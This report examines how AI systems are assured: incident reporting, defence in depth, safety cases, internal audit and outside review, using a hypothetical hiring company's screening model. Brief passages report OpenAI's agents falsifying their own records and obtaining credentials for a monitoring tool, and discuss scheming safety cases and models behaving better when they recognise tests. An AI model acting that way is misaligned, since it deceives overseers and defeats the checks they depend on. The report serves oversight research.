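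Aviation combines both approaches. US aircraft operators must report accidents to an independent investigator. Pilots and controllers can also report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details. If they promptly report an unintentional violation, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. Küsters adds that independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones, whereas the AI Act may have left a gap in its coverage of incidents during testing.

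Voluntary reporting systems can miss a great deal. In medicine, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of side effects in 2006 and found that a median of 94 per cent went unreported. Such systems can still reveal a new danger, because a few similar reports may be enough to prompt a proper study. But like the AI collections, they cannot show how common the danger is.

AI differs from aviation in ways that weaken the comparison. A pilot usually knows about a near collision, but a rejected applicant and the recruiter may never notice a faulty score. Reporting a near miss protects a pilot from a penalty, whereas it brings an AI company mainly legal costs and awkward questions. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson stays useful, but a developer may replace a model within months. A pilot also cannot rewrite the data in a crashed plane's recorder, while OpenAI's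 agents falsified some of their own records.

The closest counterpart to the pilot is the employee who sees something go wrong. California bars frontier developers from punishing staff responsible for managing these risks for telling the authorities about a serious danger or a breach of the law. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents through the confidential portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

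Confidentiality also has a drawback, because other organizations learn less from the incident. Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI's account was public. If OpenAI had told only a state office, which later published an anonymous total, Anthropic might not have known what to look for. A law could keep the first report confidential and require a public account of the cause once the danger has passed. The hiring company can publish its account without a law requiring it. If it explained that the new personnel software exports withdrawals as rejections, any other employer using that software could check its own data the same day.

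## Whether separate controls add up to confidence

The hiring company runs six controls on one system, and every one of them has gaps. The usual argument for running several anyway goes like this:

1. Every control misses some faults.
2. Different controls miss different faults.
3. A fault therefore has to get past all of them to do harm, and few faults will.

Safety engineers call this defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both appeal to it. Few people dispute that every control misses something, so the argument for defence in depth depends on whether the controls miss different things.

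### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose that evaluation, red-teaming and monitoring each miss a certain kind of fault 20 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

Now suppose that something disables all three at once 5 per cent of the time, and that they work as before the rest of the time:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.008) ≈ 5.8%

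That is about seven times higher. A fourth control with the same weakness would reduce it only to 5.2 per cent, because no number of such controls can bring it below 5 per cent. Halving the likelihood of the shared cause would reduce it to 3.3 per cent. A company should look for what its controls have in common before it buys another one.

Dung and Mai give a more extreme example. Ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but if they always failed together, having ten would be no better than having one.

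Controls can also fail together when nothing has disabled them, because some faults are hard for any control to find. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for software that one program writes and another checks. The same mathematics applies to two checks:

chance that both miss = (average miss rate of A × average miss rate of B) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the two checks tend to miss the same faults. Suppose half of all faults are easy and each check misses 5 per cent of them, while the other half are hard and each check misses 35 per cent. Each check misses 20 per cent of faults on average, but 6.25 per cent of faults get past both, not the 4 per cent found by multiplying the averages.

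### Experiments on checks that fail together

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-launch program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, while independent failures would have produced about 115. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

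Using several programs still helped. When three programs voted on each answer, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. If three programs that each failed 387 times per million had failed independently, voting would have left fewer than one failure per million.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which gives:

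effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The panel did no better than its best member, and all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and a third of the items were those people disagreed on most.

Better models may not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more errors. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance.

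These experiments compare programs or models that do the same job. A red-team exercise and a drift alarm have much less in common, so their failures may be less correlated. Nobody has yet measured whether AI systems for building, defending and attacking software all fail together, so Ghanem treats the claim that they do as a hypothesis.

The hiring company can measure one case itself, using a ratio that Ghanem proposes. In the earlier check of version 3's summaries, the automatic grader missed 8 of 20 faulty ones, or 40 per cent. Suppose people now plant errors in 50 sound summaries and the grader misses 10, or 20 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a ratio of 2, which suggests that the grader shares some of the system's blind spots. However, planted errors may be easier to spot, and 20 summaries is a small sample.

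### Shared causes at the hiring company

| Shared cause | How it weakens several controls | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The same test data | Evaluation and bias testing both rely on recruiters' judgements, so a prejudice against career breaks distorts both | Add a work test that staff grade without seeing the résumé |
| The same model as system and grader | The grader accepts mistakes it would make itself | Use ordinary programs to check dates and page counts, and people to check a sample |
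| One team | The analyst who wrongly believes that applicants never withdraw builds every test on that belief | Have someone from the personnel office choose some of the cases |
| One deadline | Staff cut all the tests short in the same week | Write a rule that an unfinished test delays the release |

Buying the grader from a different vendor helps less than it seems to, because both vendors may have trained their models on much of the same text. An ordinary program that counts pages avoids this problem, but it can find only the faults someone wrote it to find. Attackers can also make several controls fail together. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's own monitoring tool, and OpenAI concluded that its controls had to be independent of one another.

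Other employers are also a kind of safeguard, since an applicant whom one company wrongly rejects can apply to the next. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten models on invented applicants in *Monocultural Biases*, before and after the later stages of training. Those stages made the models better at choosing people by their skills, but also made their decisions more alike. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. The later figure varied from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent between demographic groups, mainly because of age. An employer that tests only its own system would not see whether other employers' systems reject the same people.

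### A small assurance case

The controls produce separate reports but no overall conclusion. An assurance case combines these reports into one argument by breaking a broad claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. It also states its assumptions and any known doubts, which specialists call defeaters. A safety case is an assurance case for the claim that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

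The assumptions that link evidence to a claim are easy to leave out. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) gives the example of a developer who claims that a model is fair because it was trained with a fairness constraint, and offers the training results as evidence. Those results support the claim only if the constraint was a reliable and appropriate way to make the model fair.

The hiring company's top claim could be: "Version 4, with a threshold of 65, is fit to screen applications for office and warehouse jobs." It needs at least five sub-claims:

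| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: the company tested the version it uses, on applicants who were not in the training data | Lineage log and hashes | Staff logged manual changes | The vendor may change its software unannounced |
| Accuracy: recruiters would usually reach the same result | Evaluation protocol and results | Recruiters can recognise a suitable applicant | They may share a prejudice |
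| Equal treatment: suitable women and men have similar chances | Error rates by group and name swaps | Applicants who do not state their sex resemble those who do | Some groups are too small to test |
| Resistance: hidden text rarely raises a score | Red-team log and retest | Applicants use tricks like the testers' | Someone may invent a new one |
| Recovery: staff will find and correct faults quickly | Monitoring records and a timed rollback | Someone reads the alarms | Rare faults may take years to appear |

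A missing lineage log weakens all five sub-claims, even if every test report is excellent. The identity sub-claim fails, so nobody can show that the reports on accuracy, equal treatment and resistance describe the version that is scoring applicants. The accuracy result may also be too high, because the test applicants could have been in the training data. Recovery is harder because staff cannot tell which versions contain a bad batch.

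Large developers have a similar problem. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) objects that outsiders cannot confirm that a laboratory tested the same system people are using, or that the test transcripts are complete.

### What reviewers found in published cases

In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. To do so, the model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and enough awareness of its own situation. DeepMind's tests suggested that it did not have both.

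*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports on a review that took about four person-months. The reviewers praised the safety case as unusually explicit, but it did not define "severe harm" or specify whether "the model" included its tools and memory. They could not tell whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on a release. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model did badly on DeepMind's tests, but only weak evidence that it would lack the same abilities in use.

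The reviewers also disputed that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither involved concealment, though both were accidents and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Still, the CrowdStrike case is a good reason to doubt that ordinary oversight would stop a single harmful change.

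Anthropic's risk reports make similar arguments. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low, but found several sub-claims weak. It worried that the model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests. METR's confidence also rested partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This record is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but a developer deciding whether to release a model does not yet have one.

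In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, although other evidence persuaded METR that the conclusion was right. An assurance case can therefore be inadequate even when its main claim is true, and readers who check only whether the reviewer agreed with the claim will miss this.

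### Objections and replies

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Leveson has criticized safety cases in other industries for this confirmation bias, and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases against several other objections, consider this one credible. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* discusses a similar worry raised by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A reader commented on Redwood Research's blog that calling a safety case a risk report would hardly change what its writers say about extreme dangers.

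The best remedy so far is to have someone try to prove the case wrong. DeepMind's reviewers wrote three "counter-cases", each a structured argument against part of the original. At the hiring company, one person could argue that version 4 is unfit and present the argument alongside the case.

A safety case can also be paperwork written after the decision has been made. After a British Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, the official review called its safety case "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise" that had missed the key dangers, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). Feakins and colleagues think AI developers risk the same mistake because they mostly use safety cases to defend a finished model at release. In aviation, engineers start the case during design and change the design when the argument fails.

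The hiring company would have benefited from starting early. If it had needed evidence that the labels were right before training version 2, somebody would have had to look at the new export. An easy way to recognise a paper exercise is to ask what the company changed because of the case.

The third difficulty is that there is no agreed way to measure confidence in a case. If the company is 90 per cent sure of each of its five sub-claims, and its doubts are independent, it can be only 59 per cent sure that all five are true (0.9⁵). If the doubts are related, that figure could be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found that 95 per cent confidence in a seven-part fragment of a safety case required 99.3 per cent confidence in each part.

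Such precision is rarely credible. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study, found little evidence that any method of calculating confidence gives trustworthy results in practice. Barrett, Fox and colleagues also found the numbers hard to justify, but thought that trying to estimate them improved the case. The hiring company would find a ranked list of its weakest sub-claims more useful than a percentage.

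### When the system changes every week

A traditional assurance case assumes a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes that people manage. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that AI agents can break all three assumptions, because prompts, tools and models change and AI may select or summarise the evidence. Continuous assurance means updating the case as the system changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends claims with version numbers, comparisons between versions, and evidence with timestamps and automatic links to earlier versions.

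In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) propose automating more of this. Their framework links each legal duty to a claim, a control and its evidence, turns results from different tools into a pass or a fail, and combines them into a status for the whole system. They compared thirteen existing frameworks and found them too dependent on documents and occasional reviews. Their own framework reached the "posture-ready" level, but on a benchmark they had designed. They demonstrated it by applying Australian government guidelines to Microsoft 365 Copilot. This shows that the method can be carried out, but it doesn't show that the method catches more faults.

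The hiring company could do a simple version in a spreadsheet. Each piece of evidence would have an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel it. A new prompt would cancel the evidence for accuracy, equal treatment and resistance, and those sub-claims would be marked "unknown" until staff repeated the tests. Missing evidence has to count as unknown too, because otherwise a broken log collector would leave every sub-claim marked as passed.

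With weekly changes, full retesting soon takes too much time. Recruiters need about 42 hours to judge 500 new applications at five minutes each, so the company would do better to group its changes into a monthly release. It should compare each release with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous version, because comparing only with the previous version can miss a slow decline. If every weekly change lowered agreement with recruiters by 0.3 points, or one or two applications in 500, no single comparison would look alarming, but after 20 weeks agreement would have fallen from 86 to 80 per cent.

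Automatic updates to confidence work best for things that programs can count. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a way to adjust confidence as indicators arrive from the running system. No indicator in the hiring company's logs would show that its recruiters are wrong about career breaks, so people still have to review the assumptions.

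### What a small deployer can leave out

Barrett, Fox and colleagues accept that a lower-risk system can need less assurance work. Car and aircraft makers have standards that set the amount of work for each level of risk, but developers of the most advanced AI models have no such standards and have to decide for themselves how much to do. DeepMind's reviewers judged how critical the system was by three criteria from car safety: how severe the harm could be, how many situations expose people to it, and whether someone can still prevent it.

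Take a shop that receives 20 applications a month and buys a scoring service without fine-tuning it. The owner reads every application and uses the scores only to decide which to read first. After meeting its legal duties, the shop could reasonably leave out a good deal:

| What the shop leaves out | What it then cannot claim |
|---|---|
| Lineage of the training data | That a fault in the vendor's data did not affect its applicants |
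| A full evaluation | Any accuracy figure for its own applicants |
| Comparing selection rates, which would mean little with 20 people a month | That the scores treat groups equally |
| Its own red-team exercise | That applicants cannot manipulate the scores |
| Statistical drift alarms | That it would notice a gradual change |

The shop should record each score and the version that produced it, keep a few old applications to score again every month, and have a way to switch the service off. This takes perhaps an hour a month. The shop can then honestly claim that a person reads every application and that it can stop using the scores at any time. It cannot claim the vendor's accuracy figure as its own, because that figure was measured on other employers' applicants.

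The size of the company matters less than what the system decides. A two-person business that automatically rejects 50,000 rental applications a year needs far more assurance than a large firm that uses a model to sort canteen menu suggestions. If the shop's owner got busy and stopped reading the applications at the bottom of the list, applicants would be rejected on their scores alone, and the shop would need evidence for the claims it had previously been able to do without.

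## Who checks the controls

Nearly all the evidence in the hiring company's assurance case comes from people who work on the system. The analyst who runs the bias test also writes the report on it, and the engineers keep the lineage log. Someone else has to check that the tests took place, the results are right and the company acted on them.

### Roles and reporting lines

Large organisations usually divide the work of checking controls among the team that runs a control, risk staff who oversee that team, internal auditors, and outside reviewers. These groups differ in what they can see and whom they answer to.

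| Who | At the hiring company | What they can see | Whom they answer to | Role in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team that runs the control | The analyst who does the bias test | Everything about that test, including any shortcuts | The head of the project | Ownership |
| Risk staff | A manager who reads the reports and tracks open problems | Reports from every project, but seldom the raw data | An executive outside the project | Support and monitoring |
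| Internal audit | An auditor from head office | In principle, any record, system or employee | The board | Assurance |
| Outside reviewer | A hired firm or an independent researcher | Whatever the contract or the law allows | The client, a regulator or the public | Assurance, if the company wants outside help |

The last column uses terms from the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Providers that sign it must assign these three responsibilities and a fourth, oversight, which belongs to the board or a similar body. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study published in October, focuses on this division of roles because it is the part of the commitment that most needs clarifying. The code also requires providers to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.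 Auditors, for example, need computing power to rerun tests rather than only read the reports.

The code does not bind the hiring company, but the company could still copy its division of roles. A company with too few people for four separate roles should at least make sure that nobody reviews their own work. Gomez and colleagues warn that an auditor recruited from a technical team may check controls they recently helped to design, unless the company imposes a cooling-off period.

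### An internal audit function for frontier developers

Gomez and colleagues (2025) propose that companies developing the most advanced models have internal auditors who report directly to the board, so the auditors would not have to pass findings through the executives they criticise. The auditors would work at three levels. Model-level audits check, for example, whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how the model behaves. System-level audits cover access controls, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level audits examine who approved a release and what they knew.

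Governance audits are the cheapest kind, and their findings stay valid longest, but they can miss what happens in the technical systems. In 2017 the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies on file, yet it failed to patch a known vulnerability, which attackers then exploited.

Employees know the systems, and using them to check the controls keeps sensitive information inside the company, but outsiders may doubt that the company can assess itself impartially. An outside firm looks more independent but needs access to that information. Gomez and colleagues consider a mixture the most flexible option, with a chief audit executive inside the company bringing in specialists when needed.

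The proposal includes a list of evidence for each phase of a model's life and pairs every item with a test. Some examples are:

| Evidence | What the auditor does with it |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Looks for decisions that the framework halted or substantially changed |
| Minutes of the board and risk committee | Checks whether the company deployed a model despite unresolved safety concerns |
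| Model weights | Confirms that the version in use is the one that passed the safety tests |
| Full red-team reports | Checks whether repairs dealt with causes or only with particular prompts |
| Incident reports | Verifies that each incident led to a suitable change |

The list is illustrative, and Gomez and colleagues did not try it out at a company.

### How a reviewer tests the bias control

Suppose the hiring company has made 24 monthly releases. Its rule requires staff to run a bias test before each release and to block the release if the missed-positive rates of women and men differ by more than 10 percentage points. An internal auditor wants to know whether staff follow the rule.

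The auditor first needs a complete list of releases. A list from the analyst might omit a release that nobody tested, so the auditor takes it from the output log, which records the version behind every score. The auditor then picks six releases at random and asks for the signed report on each. If staff had skipped the test for four of the 24, the chance of catching at least one of the four would be:

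1 − (20 ÷ 24 × 19 ÷ 23 × 18 ÷ 22 × 17 ÷ 21 × 16 ÷ 20 × 15 ÷ 19) ≈ 71%

Picking 12 releases would raise it to 95 per cent. If the analyst chose which reports to show, it could be zero.

Next come the dates. A report signed two days after the release shows that the test ran, but too late to block anything.

The auditor then checks one test in two ways. First, the auditor recalculates the rates from the stored scores and recruiters' judgements, and these should match the report exactly. Second, the auditor scores the same applications again with the stored version, and the results should match to within the usual variation between runs. If the first check fails, the report is wrong or incomplete. If only the second fails, the stored version may not be the one the analyst tested.

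Finally, the auditor looks for a release that the rule blocked. Finding none does not prove that the rule is a formality, because a fair system could easily go through 24 releases without a block. If each test includes 240 suitable women and 160 suitable men, and the system misses 20 per cent of both, the gap has a standard error of about 4 points. Chance alone would then push the gap past the 10-point limit in between 1 and 2 per cent of tests. With a 5-point limit, however, chance should have blocked about five of the 24 releases, so a record without a block would suggest that somebody was adjusting the tests until they passed.

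If the release process has never blocked a version, the auditor can use a copy of the system to submit one with a known large gap and see whether anyone stops it.

### The Carnegie Mellon method and its trial

Someone who reviews a whole system needs a way to turn many such checks into an opinion. Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, designed a method for outside reviewers and presented it at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, in June 2026. It has four parts:

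- A responsibility matrix sets out how far each of six groups, from leaders to the people the system affects, is involved at each stage of the system's life. The reviewer fills it in, because the answers differ between systems.
- An interview protocol lists questions for these groups. Leaders, for instance, have to explain which alternatives to AI they considered.
- A maturity matrix describes four grades, from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading", for 41 topics. The reviewer grades each topic twice, once for the process and once for its outcome.
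- A report template combines the grades into one of four ratings, with recommendations taken from the description of the next grade up.

The lowest rating means the reviewer did not get enough access. The second means the system falls short of baseline expectations, the third means it meets them but not best practice, and the fourth means it meets both. The weakest grade determines the overall rating, so a single "Lagging" among the 82 grades limits the system to the second rating. The missing check on new data exports could have given the hiring company the second rating however good its other controls were. Readers should therefore look at the ratings for each stage as well as the overall one.

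The researchers tried the method on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. The first was a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already retired. They interviewed four employees there. The second was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed seven people there, including three who would use the tool.

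The interviews revealed that leaders had pushed for the tagging tool largely to show that the business was doing something with AI, with little evidence that the tool was feasible. The team had not properly consulted the tool's intended users and was, in one designer's words, "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the tool affected people afterwards but could not find out. Three successive teams had worked on that tool, and some knowledge of earlier decisions had been lost as a result.

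Kim and colleagues also interviewed six experts: three from large financial companies, two lawyers at a large car company and the director of a non-profit. After a ten-minute presentation, most considered the method sound and expected professionals to find it easy to learn. But one found it too general, another thought it suited general-purpose AI less well, and a third could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for outside assurance.

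This is reasonable evidence that structured interviews can reveal problems in how an organisation builds AI, but weak evidence that the method improves systems. The researchers used the first system to develop the maturity matrix and then graded that system with it, so only the housing tool came close to a fresh test of the matrix. They interviewed no one whose housing depended on the tool. They also collected no data, performance results or documents, though the method needs these to grade outcomes. On a strict reading of the method's rules, both systems would have received the lowest rating, for inadequate access.

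The researchers recruited the experts partly through their own contacts and got part of their funding from PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services. They describe the trial as exploratory. A full test would randomly assign organisations to use the method or not and follow them for years. It should also check whether two reviewers give the same system the same grades.

### Certificates, system audits and levels of assurance

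An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an outside certifier found that an organisation's AI management system met the standard. The certifier looks for evidence including a policy, assigned roles, risk assessments, internal audits and a documented choice of controls. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter check each year. The organisation defines the scope, so a buyer should check that it covers the product on sale.

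If the hiring company got this certificate, it could claim that it manages its AI in an organised way. The certifier might ask for some bias reports to confirm that the process is in use. But the standard sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum gap between groups, so a company could be certified with a poor scoring system whose faults it has documented well.

An audit of a specific system has a narrower scope. The auditor might test version 4 against a written limit on missed positives, or calculate the selection rates that New York's Local Law 144 requires. A buyer learns more about that version, but less about whether the company will notice when version 5 goes wrong.

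Several proposals for frontier developers grade the strength of the reviewer's conclusion. Gomez and colleagues borrow two levels from existing audit standards. An auditor gives "reasonable assurance" after seeing enough suitable evidence and "limited assurance" after doing less work or seeing less evidence. Policies and organisation charts show what a company intends. Procedures show whether a control could work, and interviews and incident records show whether people use it. Only technical evidence, such as logs and test results, shows directly how the model and its safeguards behave. An auditor who has not had access to technical evidence should say so and give limited assurance.

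The hiring company could combine the three approaches by asking its vendor for a certificate, commissioning an audit of its own scoring system, and requiring both reports to state the level of assurance and the evidence behind it.

### Fifteen years of model review in US banks

US banks have the longest experience of independent model review. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7, on models used for purposes such as lending and measuring risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also adopted it in 2017.

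The guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who could get a model changed. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), this depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. The reviewers, called validators, checked whether a model's design made sense, compared its predictions with what happened, and made sure someone kept monitoring it.

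On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's name for the new version is SR 26-2.

| Subject | Old guidance | New guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it is mainly for | Those with at least $1 billion in assets | Those with more than $30 billion |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority to challenge developers | The rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
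| Internal audit | A list of tasks | A general duty to judge whether the bank manages model risk well |
| Boards and senior managers | Detailed duties and a yearly policy review | Clear roles and accountability |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned by name | Excluded |

The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but leaves banks more freedom in how to carry them out. A bank can give a simple, unimportant model little more than basic monitoring. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that regulators will not criticise a bank merely for not following the guidance. They can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

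The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank used the hiring company's language model to score applicants, the guidance would not cover it, though it could cover an older statistical model that did the same job. The bank would have to rely on its general risk management. The exclusion is awkward because the newer system is harder to understand and can change without notice. But detailed rules written in 2026 might have become outdated quickly, and in April the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI.

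The banks' experience shows that independent review of models can become routine across an industry, but it is much less clear how much harm it prevented. Neither the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) nor the OCC's bulletin gives figures on the faults that validators caught. The Federal Reserve's guidance attributes the revision to supervisory experience, feedback from banks and advances in modelling. According to Orrick, feedback from the industry suggested that banks, especially small ones, were applying the old guidance more rigidly than the regulators had intended.

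### The case for outside review

An internal auditor still depends on the company for a salary, and someone who doesn't can more easily report that a product is unfit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists other benefits of using outsiders in the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). They can confirm a developer's claims, use different methods, and supply expertise the developer lacks.

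*FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of independence. First-party evaluation happens in-house, contractors do second-party evaluation, and independent researchers do third-party evaluation. Independent researchers far outnumber any company's contractors, so they can cover more kinds of harm and respond quickly to new ones. By this definition, an auditor paid by the hiring company is a second party, although many people, including Kim and colleagues, would call that auditor a third party. Because "third party" is used in both senses, buyers should ask who paid for the review.

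Some outside reviewers produce new evidence by testing a model, and others judge the evidence a company already has. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* criticises widely cited work, including *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), for treating these as one job. The two jobs require different skills, so a security specialist at the hiring company could find a way to fool version 4 without being able to judge whether the whole assurance case is sound.

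### Money, access, standards and false comfort

Critics' most obvious worry is that developers pay the organisations that evaluate them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 published system cards, the reports that developers issue with their models. The developers had done 68 per cent of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some received funding from developers they helped to evaluate. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* goes too far when it denies that evaluation organisations are independent at all. METR took no payment for its investigation at OpenAI, and it found one of Anthropic's risk arguments inadequate despite needing the company's cooperation. But an unpaid reviewer can still be dependent on a developer, because the developer can refuse access next time.

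The best evidence on payment comes from pollution auditing. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a two-year experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so payment may not explain the whole effect. The result may also apply less well to AI, because it is easier to repeat an emissions measurement than to agree on whether a safety argument is adequate.

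Access is a harder problem. In 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk mainly through the company's answers to detailed questions, without inspecting most of the sensitive evidence itself. Its later investigation at OpenAI covered only agreed questions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes exit clauses that let a developer keep unfavourable findings from the public, who then learn only that a review took place. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted better terms for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. They gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval, though the published text does not mark every place where context is missing.

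Developers have good reason to protect model weights, but sensitivity is a weak excuse for refusing all outside review. They can let reviewers work in a sealed computing environment from which nothing can be copied. They can also limit the length of access and the number of queries, as OpenAI did when it gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, access to two models' hidden reasoning.

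Reviewers also lack settled standards. Kim and colleagues had to define best practice partly from their own experience, and their interviewees mostly described internal rules that differed between organisations. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, writes that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A reviewer can test a company against its own written rules, as the auditor did with the hiring company's bias test. Lenient rules are easier to pass, so the reviewer should report the rule next to the result.

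A favourable review can make people less careful. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A recruiter who hears that auditors approved version 4 may stop questioning its scores, even if the audit covered only hidden text in résumés. A clear statement of scope on the report's first page helps, but not if the company advertises the audit and nobody reads the report.

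### Whether companies act on the findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November, looked for changes that followed outside reviews. It collected 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. Of those findings, 179 met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them (86 per cent), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model.

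The companies may have done more than this suggests, because a response counted only if the company publicly linked it to the finding. For the 154 cases, the public cannot tell a quiet repair from no repair. The other 25 are evidence that outside findings sometimes lead to changes. Governments added little pressure. Of a wider group of 211 adverse findings, 40 had a documented effect on policy, and only one of those involved binding action.

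A more demanding follow-up could change this. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes requiring a company to document what it did about each finding and why. The reviewer would then test each fix and check that it had not broken anything else. The company and a public oversight body would get the full report. If a review covered both a developer and a deployer, each would see the findings about its own system but not the other's secrets. The hiring company could learn how the vendor's model performs on its applications without seeing how the vendor trained it.

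Frontier developers have so far promised less. In early December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The commitments are voluntary and set no completion date for the audits, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.
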